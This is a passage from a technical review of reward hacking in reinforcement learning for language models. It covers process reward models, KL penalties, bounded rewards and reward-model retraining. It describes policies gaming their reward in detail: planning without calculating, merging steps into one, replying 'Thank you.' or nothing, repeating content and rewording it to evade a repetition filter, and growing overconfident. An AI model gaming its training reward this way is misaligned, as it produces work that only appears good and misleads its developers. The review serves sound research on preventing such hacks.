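As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight. Cheng and colleagues use $T=0.1$, which leaves a small incentive for filler. If the steps score 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, the weighted scores add up to 0.74. Adding five filler steps that each score 0.9 takes weight away from the 0.7 and raises the total to 0.80. The gain is limited because the total can never exceed the highest single score.

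The next table applies each rule to the original example and to a response containing only "Thank you.", which also scores 0.9. Clip uses $\eta=0.95$, and the figures exclude any reward for a correct answer.

| Rule | Three real steps | With five filler steps | "Thank you." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Clip | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

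All three repairs stop filler from raising the return. But Clip now favours the empty reply, and taking the minimum gives that reply the same return as a full solution.

### PURE's results

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 math problems, using process scores alone, verified answers alone, or both. In the combined runs, the software used process scores for every problem but checked the answers to only 800, chosen at random. The table shows the average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

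| Model | Before RL | Process scores | Verified answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training collapsed at step 25 when it used sums instead of the minimum. With the minimum, runs that used process scores reached the same accuracy on one benchmark as runs that used verified answers, in about 30% of the training steps.

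The averages make both approaches look somewhat better than they were. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beat verified answers by 5.0 points, but 4.5 of these came from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, but a developer without verified answers would not have known which one to keep. Every run that used process scores alone eventually showed reward hacking. In one run, at about step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

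### Three ways to hack the step scores

Cheng and colleagues describe three reward hacks. The first appeared when they summed the step rewards. The policy planned a solution without carrying it out, because planning steps scored higher than calculations. In one case, it listed seven steps for evaluating a trigonometric expression but never put in the numbers. Using the minimum step reward instead of the sum prevented this.

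The second hack came from how they computed advantages. An early version subtracted, from each step's reward, the average reward per step in other responses to the same problem. If those responses each have three steps and a total reward of 0.9, this average is 0.3. A one-step response with the same total has an advantage of $0.9-0.3=0.6$, while a nine-step response has $0.9-9\times0.3=-1.8$. The policy learned to write its whole solution without blank lines, so the PRM treated it as a single step. They fixed this with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

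The third hack is the empty reply in the table. Policies trained on process scores alone ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a polite phrase can pass as a harmless opening. Using the minimum step score makes this worse, since additional steps can lower the minimum but not raise it. Cheng and colleagues consider this hack inevitable with the current design of PRMs.

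Verified answers helped because an empty reply is never correct, and training stayed stable with one problem in ten checked. But the hack could still earn more reward than real solutions if the PRM overrates it by enough. The policy has no information about which problems have a checked answer, so a verified reward of 1 adds at most 0.1 to its average return. If "Thank you." scores 0.95 and the worst step of a typical real solution scores 0.8, always writing "Thank you." earns 0.95 on average, while real solutions earn at most 0.9. The checked problems may have kept training stable by keeping the policy from drifting towards the hack.

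The checker also misses some bad responses. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores, training collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the policy had begun to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, and the policy learned to repeat itself within five updates. The researchers then withheld the reward from responses that a program flagged as repetitive, but the policy learned to repeat the same content in different words.

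### Updating step rewards with verified answers

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) keeps the process reward model up to date by retraining it as the policy changes. Like the rewards that Zhong and colleagues take from a DPO model, its token rewards are log-ratios between a trained model $\pi_\phi$ and a reference model. However, $\pi_\phi$ learns from correct and incorrect answers instead of preferences. As *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) explains, the token rewards add up to a reward $r_\phi$ for the whole response, so training $\sigma(r_\phi)$ to predict whether the answer is correct produces token rewards without step labels. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement in that study.

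*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains how PRIME uses this reward during training. In each round:

1. The policy writes several responses to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The software updates $\pi_\phi$ to predict these verdicts better.
3. It computes token rewards from the updated $\pi_\phi$.
4. It combines them with the verified rewards, compares each response with the others for the same problem, and updates the policy.

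The second step can correct a hack soon after it appears, whereas a fixed PRM would keep rewarding it. Suppose $\pi_\phi$ gives a padded response a total reward of 3, which is equivalent to predicting a 95% chance that its answer is correct. If the checker marks the answer wrong, the loss is high, at about 3.05, and the update lowers the rewards of the tokens in that response.

But the verdict still depends only on the final answer. If the policy adds filler to correct solutions, the filler receives part of the credit. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 also counts as correct because it gives 1/4, and $\pi_\phi$ can learn that the method is bad only if it sees other problems where the method fails. PRIME therefore makes the reward denser and harder to exploit for long, but loses much of the independent judgement of reasoning that made PRMs attractive.

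In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a published PRIME model averaged 48.9%, close to PURE's results with either process scores or verified answers alone. The training recipes differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of PRIME's rewards. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which implicit token rewards fitted their training data as well as explicit PRMs but often generalised poorly. This would make PRIME's constant updates necessary, and each update requires new verdicts.

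### Evidence on longer training

Policies could still hack process scores in 2026 when researchers used them alone. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the scores of two PRMs, one supervised with human labels and one trained without them. The policy hacked both. With the supervised PRM, it wrote empty or meaningless responses, which is Cheng and colleagues' third hack.

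The researchers then trained a supervised PRM on labels generated by the unsupervised one. Empty responses disappeared, but the policy instead put its full solution into one long step. The choice of labels seems to affect which hack emerges. A long step that contains a real solution is less harmful than an empty response, but it receives only one score, so the reward is no longer dense.

PRMs may be easy to exploit because they respond to how a solution reads. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites earlier work which found that PRMs often rely on shallow signs of consistency rather than on whether one step follows from another. In Zhang's audit of 42 papers on credit assignment, 32 proposed methods that explicitly address weak checks on individual steps.

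Cheng and colleagues suggest generative PRMs, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, as a possible solution. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that such a model helped with difficult problems but gave scores close to 0 or 1. Because PURE uses the minimum step score, scores like these would reduce the process reward to little more than pass or fail for the whole solution. The generative PRM was also more likely to reject later steps after rejecting an earlier one.

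Another proposal is to give a language-model judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for each step. A criterion such as "this step brings the solution closer" would target filler, which a label for correctness does not. The judge still has to decide whether a step meets the criterion, and the policy can learn to write steps that only appear to meet it. Wang and colleagues' classification of risks includes rubric grading among the evaluators that a policy can learn to manipulate, but it does not test long training. It is still unknown whether rubric-based step rewards stay useful for longer during training than other process scores.

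The length of training matters for all these results. PURE's runs and DeepSeek's first reasoning run both used 512 responses per training step, but DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps, with rule-based rewards, while PURE's longest planned runs were 1,000 steps. PURE's process scores failed at about step 270 when used alone. The models differed greatly in size, so the comparison is rough, but success over a few hundred steps is weak evidence of what would happen in training on DeepSeek's scale.

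### Tasks without an answer checker

Process rewards can be hard to transfer, even between kinds of formal reasoning. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of dividing solutions into steps and scoring them, including language-model judges, rules that checked intermediate values, and entropy-based measures. None provided a useful training signal at any of three model sizes. Where a plausible signal existed, it differed substantially between linear algebra and logical inference.

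Clip, Delta and the minimum need only scores, so developers could also apply them to tasks judged by human preference, such as dialogue, for which Yin and colleagues use segment rewards. They would limit the gain from padding there too. But the minimum assumes that one bad step ruins the result. This is reasonable for a proof, where a false step invalidates the conclusion, but an essay can be good despite a weak sentence. Training a policy to maximise the score of its weakest sentence would favour short, cautious writing.

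PRIME and PURE's combined runs also require a way to tell which answers are correct. For an essay or advice, the obvious substitute is a reward model trained on preferences, but the policy can exploit that too. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that language-model judges worked well for comparing short answers with known solutions but did not extend well to long or open-ended writing.

For general requests, DeepSeek used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, the model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. The gain may overstate the improvement for users, since DeepSeek had a language model label the preference pairs with a prompt in Arena-Hard's format.

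PURE's training runs on process scores alone are probably the closest guide to what would happen without a checker. The policy improved for a few hundred steps and then learned to write "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues could see the collapse because they still recorded how many answers were correct, though training did not use this count. For essays or advice, developers would have no such record, so they would need regular human evaluations to notice the same failure.

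## What each approach prevents and how they combine

Whether two methods are worth combining depends on which failures each one prevents. A process reward can penalize false steps that a KL penalty would not, but it might also encourage a drift into strange text, which a KL penalty can stop. Published experiments rarely compare methods under the same conditions, so a small invented example is a useful starting point.

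### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a policy can write only four responses to a prompt. The plain answer is short and correct. The padded answer adds filler that annotators tend to like, so the reward model overrates it even though its training data contain many such answers. The thorough answer is the best of the four. The gibberish answer is unlike anything in the preference data, and the reward model scores it far too high. The numbers are made up. The last two columns show how often the optimal policy under a KL penalty writes each response.

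| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value | KL, $\beta=1$ | KL, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 1 | 1 | 19.8% | 42.6% |
| Padded | 30% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Thorough | 9.99% | 2 | 2 | 9.0% | 11.7% |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | 10 | −2 | 26.8% | 0.6% |
| Average true value | 0.95 | | | 0.06 | 0.87 |

With $\beta=1$, the policy writes gibberish about 27% of the time. Doubling $\beta$ nearly eliminates the gibberish, but the policy still writes the padded answer 45% of the time because the reference model already writes it often. Both policies are worse than the reference model, and no other finite $\beta$ would produce a policy that beats it. Over the reference model's responses, the proxy reward and the true value have a correlation of about −0.35, mostly because of the padded answer. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee assumes a positive correlation,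 so it does not apply here. Adding the chi-squared term from χPO with $\beta=1$ cuts the gibberish to 0.07% but again leaves the padded answer at 45%.

A support limit like BSPO's rules out the gibberish but allows the other three responses. Without another constraint, the policy learns to give the padded answer, which has the highest proxy reward of the three.

Reward redistribution spreads the gibberish's 10 points over its tokens, but the return is still 10, so without a penalty the best policy writes gibberish. With a KL penalty, the percentages in the table don't change.

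Now suppose a segment reward deducts 2 points from the padded answer for its filler, which lowers its return to 0.5. The gibberish still has the highest return, unless the segment model penalises it too. With both the deduction and the support limit, the permitted returns are 1, 0.5 and 2, so the policy chooses the thorough answer, which neither method achieves alone.

Adding the deduction to a KL penalty also helps if the penalty is strong enough. With $\beta=2$, the average true value rises to 1.02, above the reference model's 0.95. With $\beta=1$, it falls to −0.21. The deduction moves probability from the padded answer to the other responses in proportion to what they already had, which raises the share of gibberish from 27% to 43%.

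The example favours the combination because it assumes that every method reaches its optimum, that the support estimate separates the gibberish from the thorough answer, and that the segment model recognises filler. If the thorough answer contained a rare but correct name that fell below the support threshold, the policy would choose the plain answer. If the deduction were 0.4 instead of 2, the padded answer would still score highest, at 2.1. The example also ignores learning speed, which is redistribution's main benefit.

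### The seven approaches side by side

| Approach | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Cost | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL and chi-squared penalties | Overrated responses that the reference model rarely writes | Overrated responses that it often writes | Running the reference model, tuning $\beta$ | In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF runs, gold reward rose with either penalty and fell sharply without one |
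| BSPO | Tokens that are implausible in the preference data | Overrated responses made of plausible tokens | A critic and a shared tokenizer | Gold reward kept rising for Dai and colleagues, though later tests by Ono and colleagues were mixed |
| Ensembles and pessimistic rewards | Errors on which plausible reward models disagree | Errors that they share | Several reward models, or access to embeddings and training data | A small KL penalty plus a conservative ensemble stopped over-optimization in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* |
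| Latent-space and gradient penalties | Outliers and narrow peaks in the reward | Hacks that look ordinary or change the score smoothly | A new reward model, or a second gradient per update | Accuracy on school math rose by 30 points in Ackermann and colleagues' larger runs, and collapsed without a penalty |
| Redistribution | A sparse signal | Every error in the reward model | Very little for ABC and RED, more for sentence-based methods | ABC beat ordinary RLHF in 69% of comparisons by a language-model judge |
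| Token and segment rewards | Sparse signals, and in-distribution errors if the judgements are new | Errors in the new judgements, which can add up over a long response | Annotation or extra reward models, and balancing their weights | People found fewer factual errors in Wu and colleagues' answers |
| Process reward models | Bad reasoning behind a right answer | Filler, empty replies and steps that only look correct | Step labels, and usually some verified answers | Cheng and colleagues got their best results by checking one answer in ten |

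Only fine-grained judgements and process labels bring in information that the original score lacked.

### Combinations that researchers have tested

Developers already combine the two families when they train on dense rewards with a per-token KL penalty. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes that in standard RLHF the KL term is the only feedback a policy gets on its intermediate tokens. Wu et al. and Zhong et al. both add dense rewards to the KL term, but their main comparisons vary the reward, so they provide little evidence of how much the penalty contributes.

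A developer who switches to dense rewards may also weaken the KL penalty by accident. The optimal policy under this penalty depends on the return and $\beta$ only through their ratio. If a response used to score 2 and its ten segments now score 0.8 each, its return rises from 2 to 8. If all returns grow fourfold, keeping the old $\beta$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by four with the old returns.

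Chen and colleagues come closest to testing how reward density interacts with a constraint. They trained policies with a KL penalty and varied how they divided the score. KL divergence was similar in all runs at first, but by the end it was highest with their full method, which divides the score among sentences and then tokens, followed by token-level division alone, sentence-level division alone and ordinary RLHF. The final proxy reward followed the same order. The denser signals therefore moved the policy further from the reference model under the same penalty.

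Without a gold reward, nobody can tell whether that extra distance went past the peak in true quality. The full method beat sentence-level division in 54.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini and lost in 35.4%, so the extra distance had probably not done much harm yet. Until late in training, sentence-level division earned more proxy reward than token-level division at a smaller KL divergence, which would be useful to a developer with a tight limit on that divergence.

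BSPO combines the families differently, by expressing a constraint as a value for each token. Dense, per-token signals are therefore useful for constraints as well as rewards.

*ERPO* (2026), a method for reasoning models, multiplies a dense, per-token signal by the sign of the whole response's advantage, so training discourages a confident token if the answer turns out to be wrong. This protects against hacking only as far as the outcome reward is reliable. The sign is usually right when a program checks the answer, but if a learned reward model overrates gibberish, the response's advantage is positive and the token signal would reinforce the gibberish.

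A limited search found no experiment that varies the constraint and reward density independently and measures the results with a gold reward. It would need at least four runs: one with neither a constraint nor dense rewards, one with each alone, and one with both. It would also need to track gold reward throughout each run, because dense rewards affect how quickly the policy changes.

### Combinations that remain proposals

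The most obvious untested combination is to give each token its own reward and lower that reward only when the reward model is uncertain about the token. Existing methods, such as those in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) and the work of Hahami and colleagues, estimate uncertainty only for whole responses.

Applying a pessimistic penalty to tokens instead of whole responses is difficult because errors in token rewards may be correlated. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the error in each token's reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, or a variance of 0.01. If the errors are independent, their sum has a variance of 1. If they are perfectly correlated, the variance is 100. A penalty that adds up the token variances is 1 in both cases, so it would be far too weak against a policy that repeats one overrated phrase, which is the case where pessimism matters most.

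A simpler approach would be to compute a pessimistic score for the whole response and then redistribute it across its tokens. The return would stay pessimistic, and the policy would still get a signal at every token. Chan and colleagues suggested something similar for ABC but did not test it.

Combining a support limit with segment rewards, which worked in the invented example, can also require changing the value assigned to unsupported tokens. BSPO sets this value to −15, which is low enough when the reward model gives one score at the end. If a response has 40 segments left and each can score as low as −1, the value of continuing could be as low as −40. An unsupported token would then have a higher value than finishing a poor response. A developer would have to lower the minimum to match the lowest possible sum of segment rewards, and such a large negative value could make the critic harder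 to train.

### Bounding the reward

The gibberish does so much damage in the example because its score is 10, far above the others. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limit how much any score can be worth. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the proxy reward with

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

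where $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a response that the reference model wrote to the same prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the new response to the reference one. The default setting averages the result over ten reference responses, but one worked about as well.

With the plain answer as the reference, PAR changes the four rewards to 0.50, 0.82, 0.73 and 0.9999. The gibberish's lead over the padded answer shrinks from 7.5 to 0.18. Because the sigmoid has a slope of one quarter at zero, $\beta=0.25$ is comparable to $\beta=1$ with the original scores. At that setting, the KL-optimal policy produces gibberish 0.04% of the time instead of 27%, but the padded answer's share rises to 56%. PAR keeps the ranking of the four responses, so without any penalty the best policy would still produce gibberish.

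Fu and colleagues give two reasons for using the sigmoid. The first is that very large rewards make returns vary widely, so PPO's critic has trouble predicting them. They prove that the variance of the discounted return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but this limit is a million at their setting of $\gamma=0.999$, so the theorem explains little. The variance of any reward between 0 and 1 is, however, at most one quarter. The second is that high scores are less trustworthy. The predicted preference tracked a judge's win rates up to about 0.8, which is a lead of 1.4 points over the reference response, and became less informative above that. The sigmoid is steepest where training begins and flattens as scores enter this less informative range.

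The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table shows some of the results, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the starting model as the opponent.

| Reward | Length-corrected win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Average length | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
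| One reward model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clipping also bounds the reward but failed, probably because its limits rise with the running mean. In a second epoch, the policies trained on weight-averaged and rescaled rewards began to over-optimize, while PAR's win rate stayed high. The policy trained on the original score had a weak KL penalty, weighted at 0.005. In another test, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so part of PAR's lead might disappear against a well-tuned penalty. PAR's answers were also a third longer than the starting model's, which fits the prediction from the example that bounding the reward does not remove its bias toward padding.

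On a second dataset, PAR prevented PPO from collapsing with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but made little difference with Qwen3-4B, which had not collapsed without it. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic and already divides each advantage by the spread of its group's rewards. When GRPO trained Llama3.1-8B on the original score, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. With PAR it ended near 62%, while DPO reached about 74%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so a developer loses little by stopping training at a slightly wrong time.

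PAR needs only a score, so it could be combined with methods from either family. The published tests combine it with a per-token KL penalty. With dense rewards, the bound has to apply to the whole response. Applying the sigmoid to each segment separately would give every segment of ordinary quality about 0.5, so ten more such segments would add about 5 to the return. Redistributing one PAR value over the tokens would avoid this, but Fu and colleagues did not try it.

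### Retraining the reward model on fresh responses

Retraining the reward model on labeled responses from the current policy enlarges the region where the reward model is reliable, rather than keeping the policy inside that region. In the four-response example, 1,000 responses from the reference model would contain the gibberish 0.1 times on average, so annotators would probably never see it. The policy trained with $\beta=1$ would produce it about 268 times in 1,000. Suppose annotators reject it and the new reward model scores it at −2. The next KL-optimal policy almost never produces gibberish, but it produces the padded answer 61% of the time, because annotators who like padding confirm that answer's high score.

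Wolf and colleagues give the best evidence that retraining helps. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model more data. Reward models trained on just the newest 1,000 labels still kept the gold reward above zero at distances where the first round's policy had collapsed. Fresh responses therefore seem to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

Combining the reward models from different rounds was less effective than pooling the labels. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores (an ensemble) or their weights did about as well as using only the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, ensembles improved the most and performed nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

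Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can also reinforce the errors a policy exploits. Each policy generates the data for the next reward model, but PPO ignores this effect. They derive the reward that a policy should maximise if it took the next retraining into account:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\; -H^{-1}\nabla_{\phi}\,\ell(x,y)\big\rangle$$

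Here $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on the response, $\phi$ its parameters, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss, and $\bar g$ the average gradient of the reward over the policy's responses. The second term estimates how adding this response to the training data would change the average reward of the policy's responses.

With a squared-error loss and a true value of $U$, the formula becomes

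$$\tilde r = r-(r-U)\,\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r$$

If the final product is 0.5, a response that the reward model overrates by 2 points loses 1 point, and one that it underrates by 2 gains 1. Computing $H^{-1}$ for a large model takes too much computation, so their method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term as a penalty. They report that it prevented the collapse in small simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

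This does not necessarily contradict Wolf and colleagues. Gauthier and colleagues' theory assumes that the reward model is trained only on the current policy's responses, and in their small-scale tests collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Pooling old labels and restarting the policy, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, may prevent some of the same feedback. The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and that retraining nearly reaches it, which is doubtful for a neural network. If $U$ comes from biased annotators, the correction favours whatever they overrate.

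### Removing one bias can strengthen another

The strongest objection to many of these remedies is that when they fix one flaw, the policy may exploit another. This happened in the example, where penalizing padding with $\beta=1$ produced more gibberish, and in process-reward training, where policies that could no longer gain from filler wrote one long step or an empty reply.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, with four random seeds per setting. The largest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right.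 Runs without the length penalty showed none of these changes.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. Shorter answers have less room for caveats, and reward models tend to favour confident text. But the increase in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy. The length penalty may also have directly caused part of that loss by cutting reasoning that the policy needed. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and there was no clear change in the policy's tendency to give in to users.

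They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot always reveal the problem, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. In the four-response example, suppose the test set contains the plain, padded and thorough answers but no gibberish. The deduction for padding then looks like a clear improvement. If the reference model never writes gibberish, the deduction does raise the average true value, from 0.82 to 1.17 with $\beta=1$. If the reference model writes gibberish once in 10,000 responses, the same deduction lowers the average from 0.06 to −0.21. The test results are identical in both cases because the test set does not show whether the policy can produce gibberish.

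The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. However, Lamparth and colleagues found related problems in a published correction for length bias. When all prompts were pooled, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction.

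A survey of 30 published methods found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. The survey recommends training or best-of-$n$ sampling with at least two reference models, then measuring true quality together with length, confidence and flattery. This can rule out the replacement of one bias by another only among the features measured.

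The objection applies most directly to methods that change the reward for one feature, such as a deduction for padding or a reward model for relevance. KL penalties and support limits do not target a feature, so they are less likely to push the policy towards a particular substitute, and they limit how far the policy can move to find one. This is a good reason to combine them with added signals, although the evidence for the combination is still mostly indirect.

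Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, offer a way to look for substitutes in advance. They sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. For any feature $f$, the forecast is

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\approx\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\;r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

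where $\kappa$ depends on the optimiser and the length of training. A feature should become more common if responses that contain it gain more from the change than other responses to the same prompt.

They tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and 54 training runs, changing how much the reward model valued headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Across six of the eight edits, the forecasts explained 82% of the changes in headers, lists and length after 200 steps. The researchers excluded the other two edits, which raised the reward for summaries and lowered it for headers, under a rule they had set beforehand, because response length ran out of control.

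The same formula can forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward without requiring a named feature. Over the first 30 steps, its ranking of the edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking of their actual effects. By step 200, the order of the artificial edits had reversed, but the order of real reward-model upgrades had not.

The four-response example suggests one reason why such forecasts become inaccurate during training. For the policy trained with $\beta=1$, the formula predicts that deducting 2 points from the reward for padding will raise the share of gibberish by 24 percentage points, while the exact increase is 17. For the reference model, it predicts an increase of only 0.006 percentage points, and a sample of a few thousand responses would probably contain no gibberish. Wang and colleagues found that the forecast could grow or change sign when they recomputed it at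 a later checkpoint, so a developer would need to repeat it as the policy changes.
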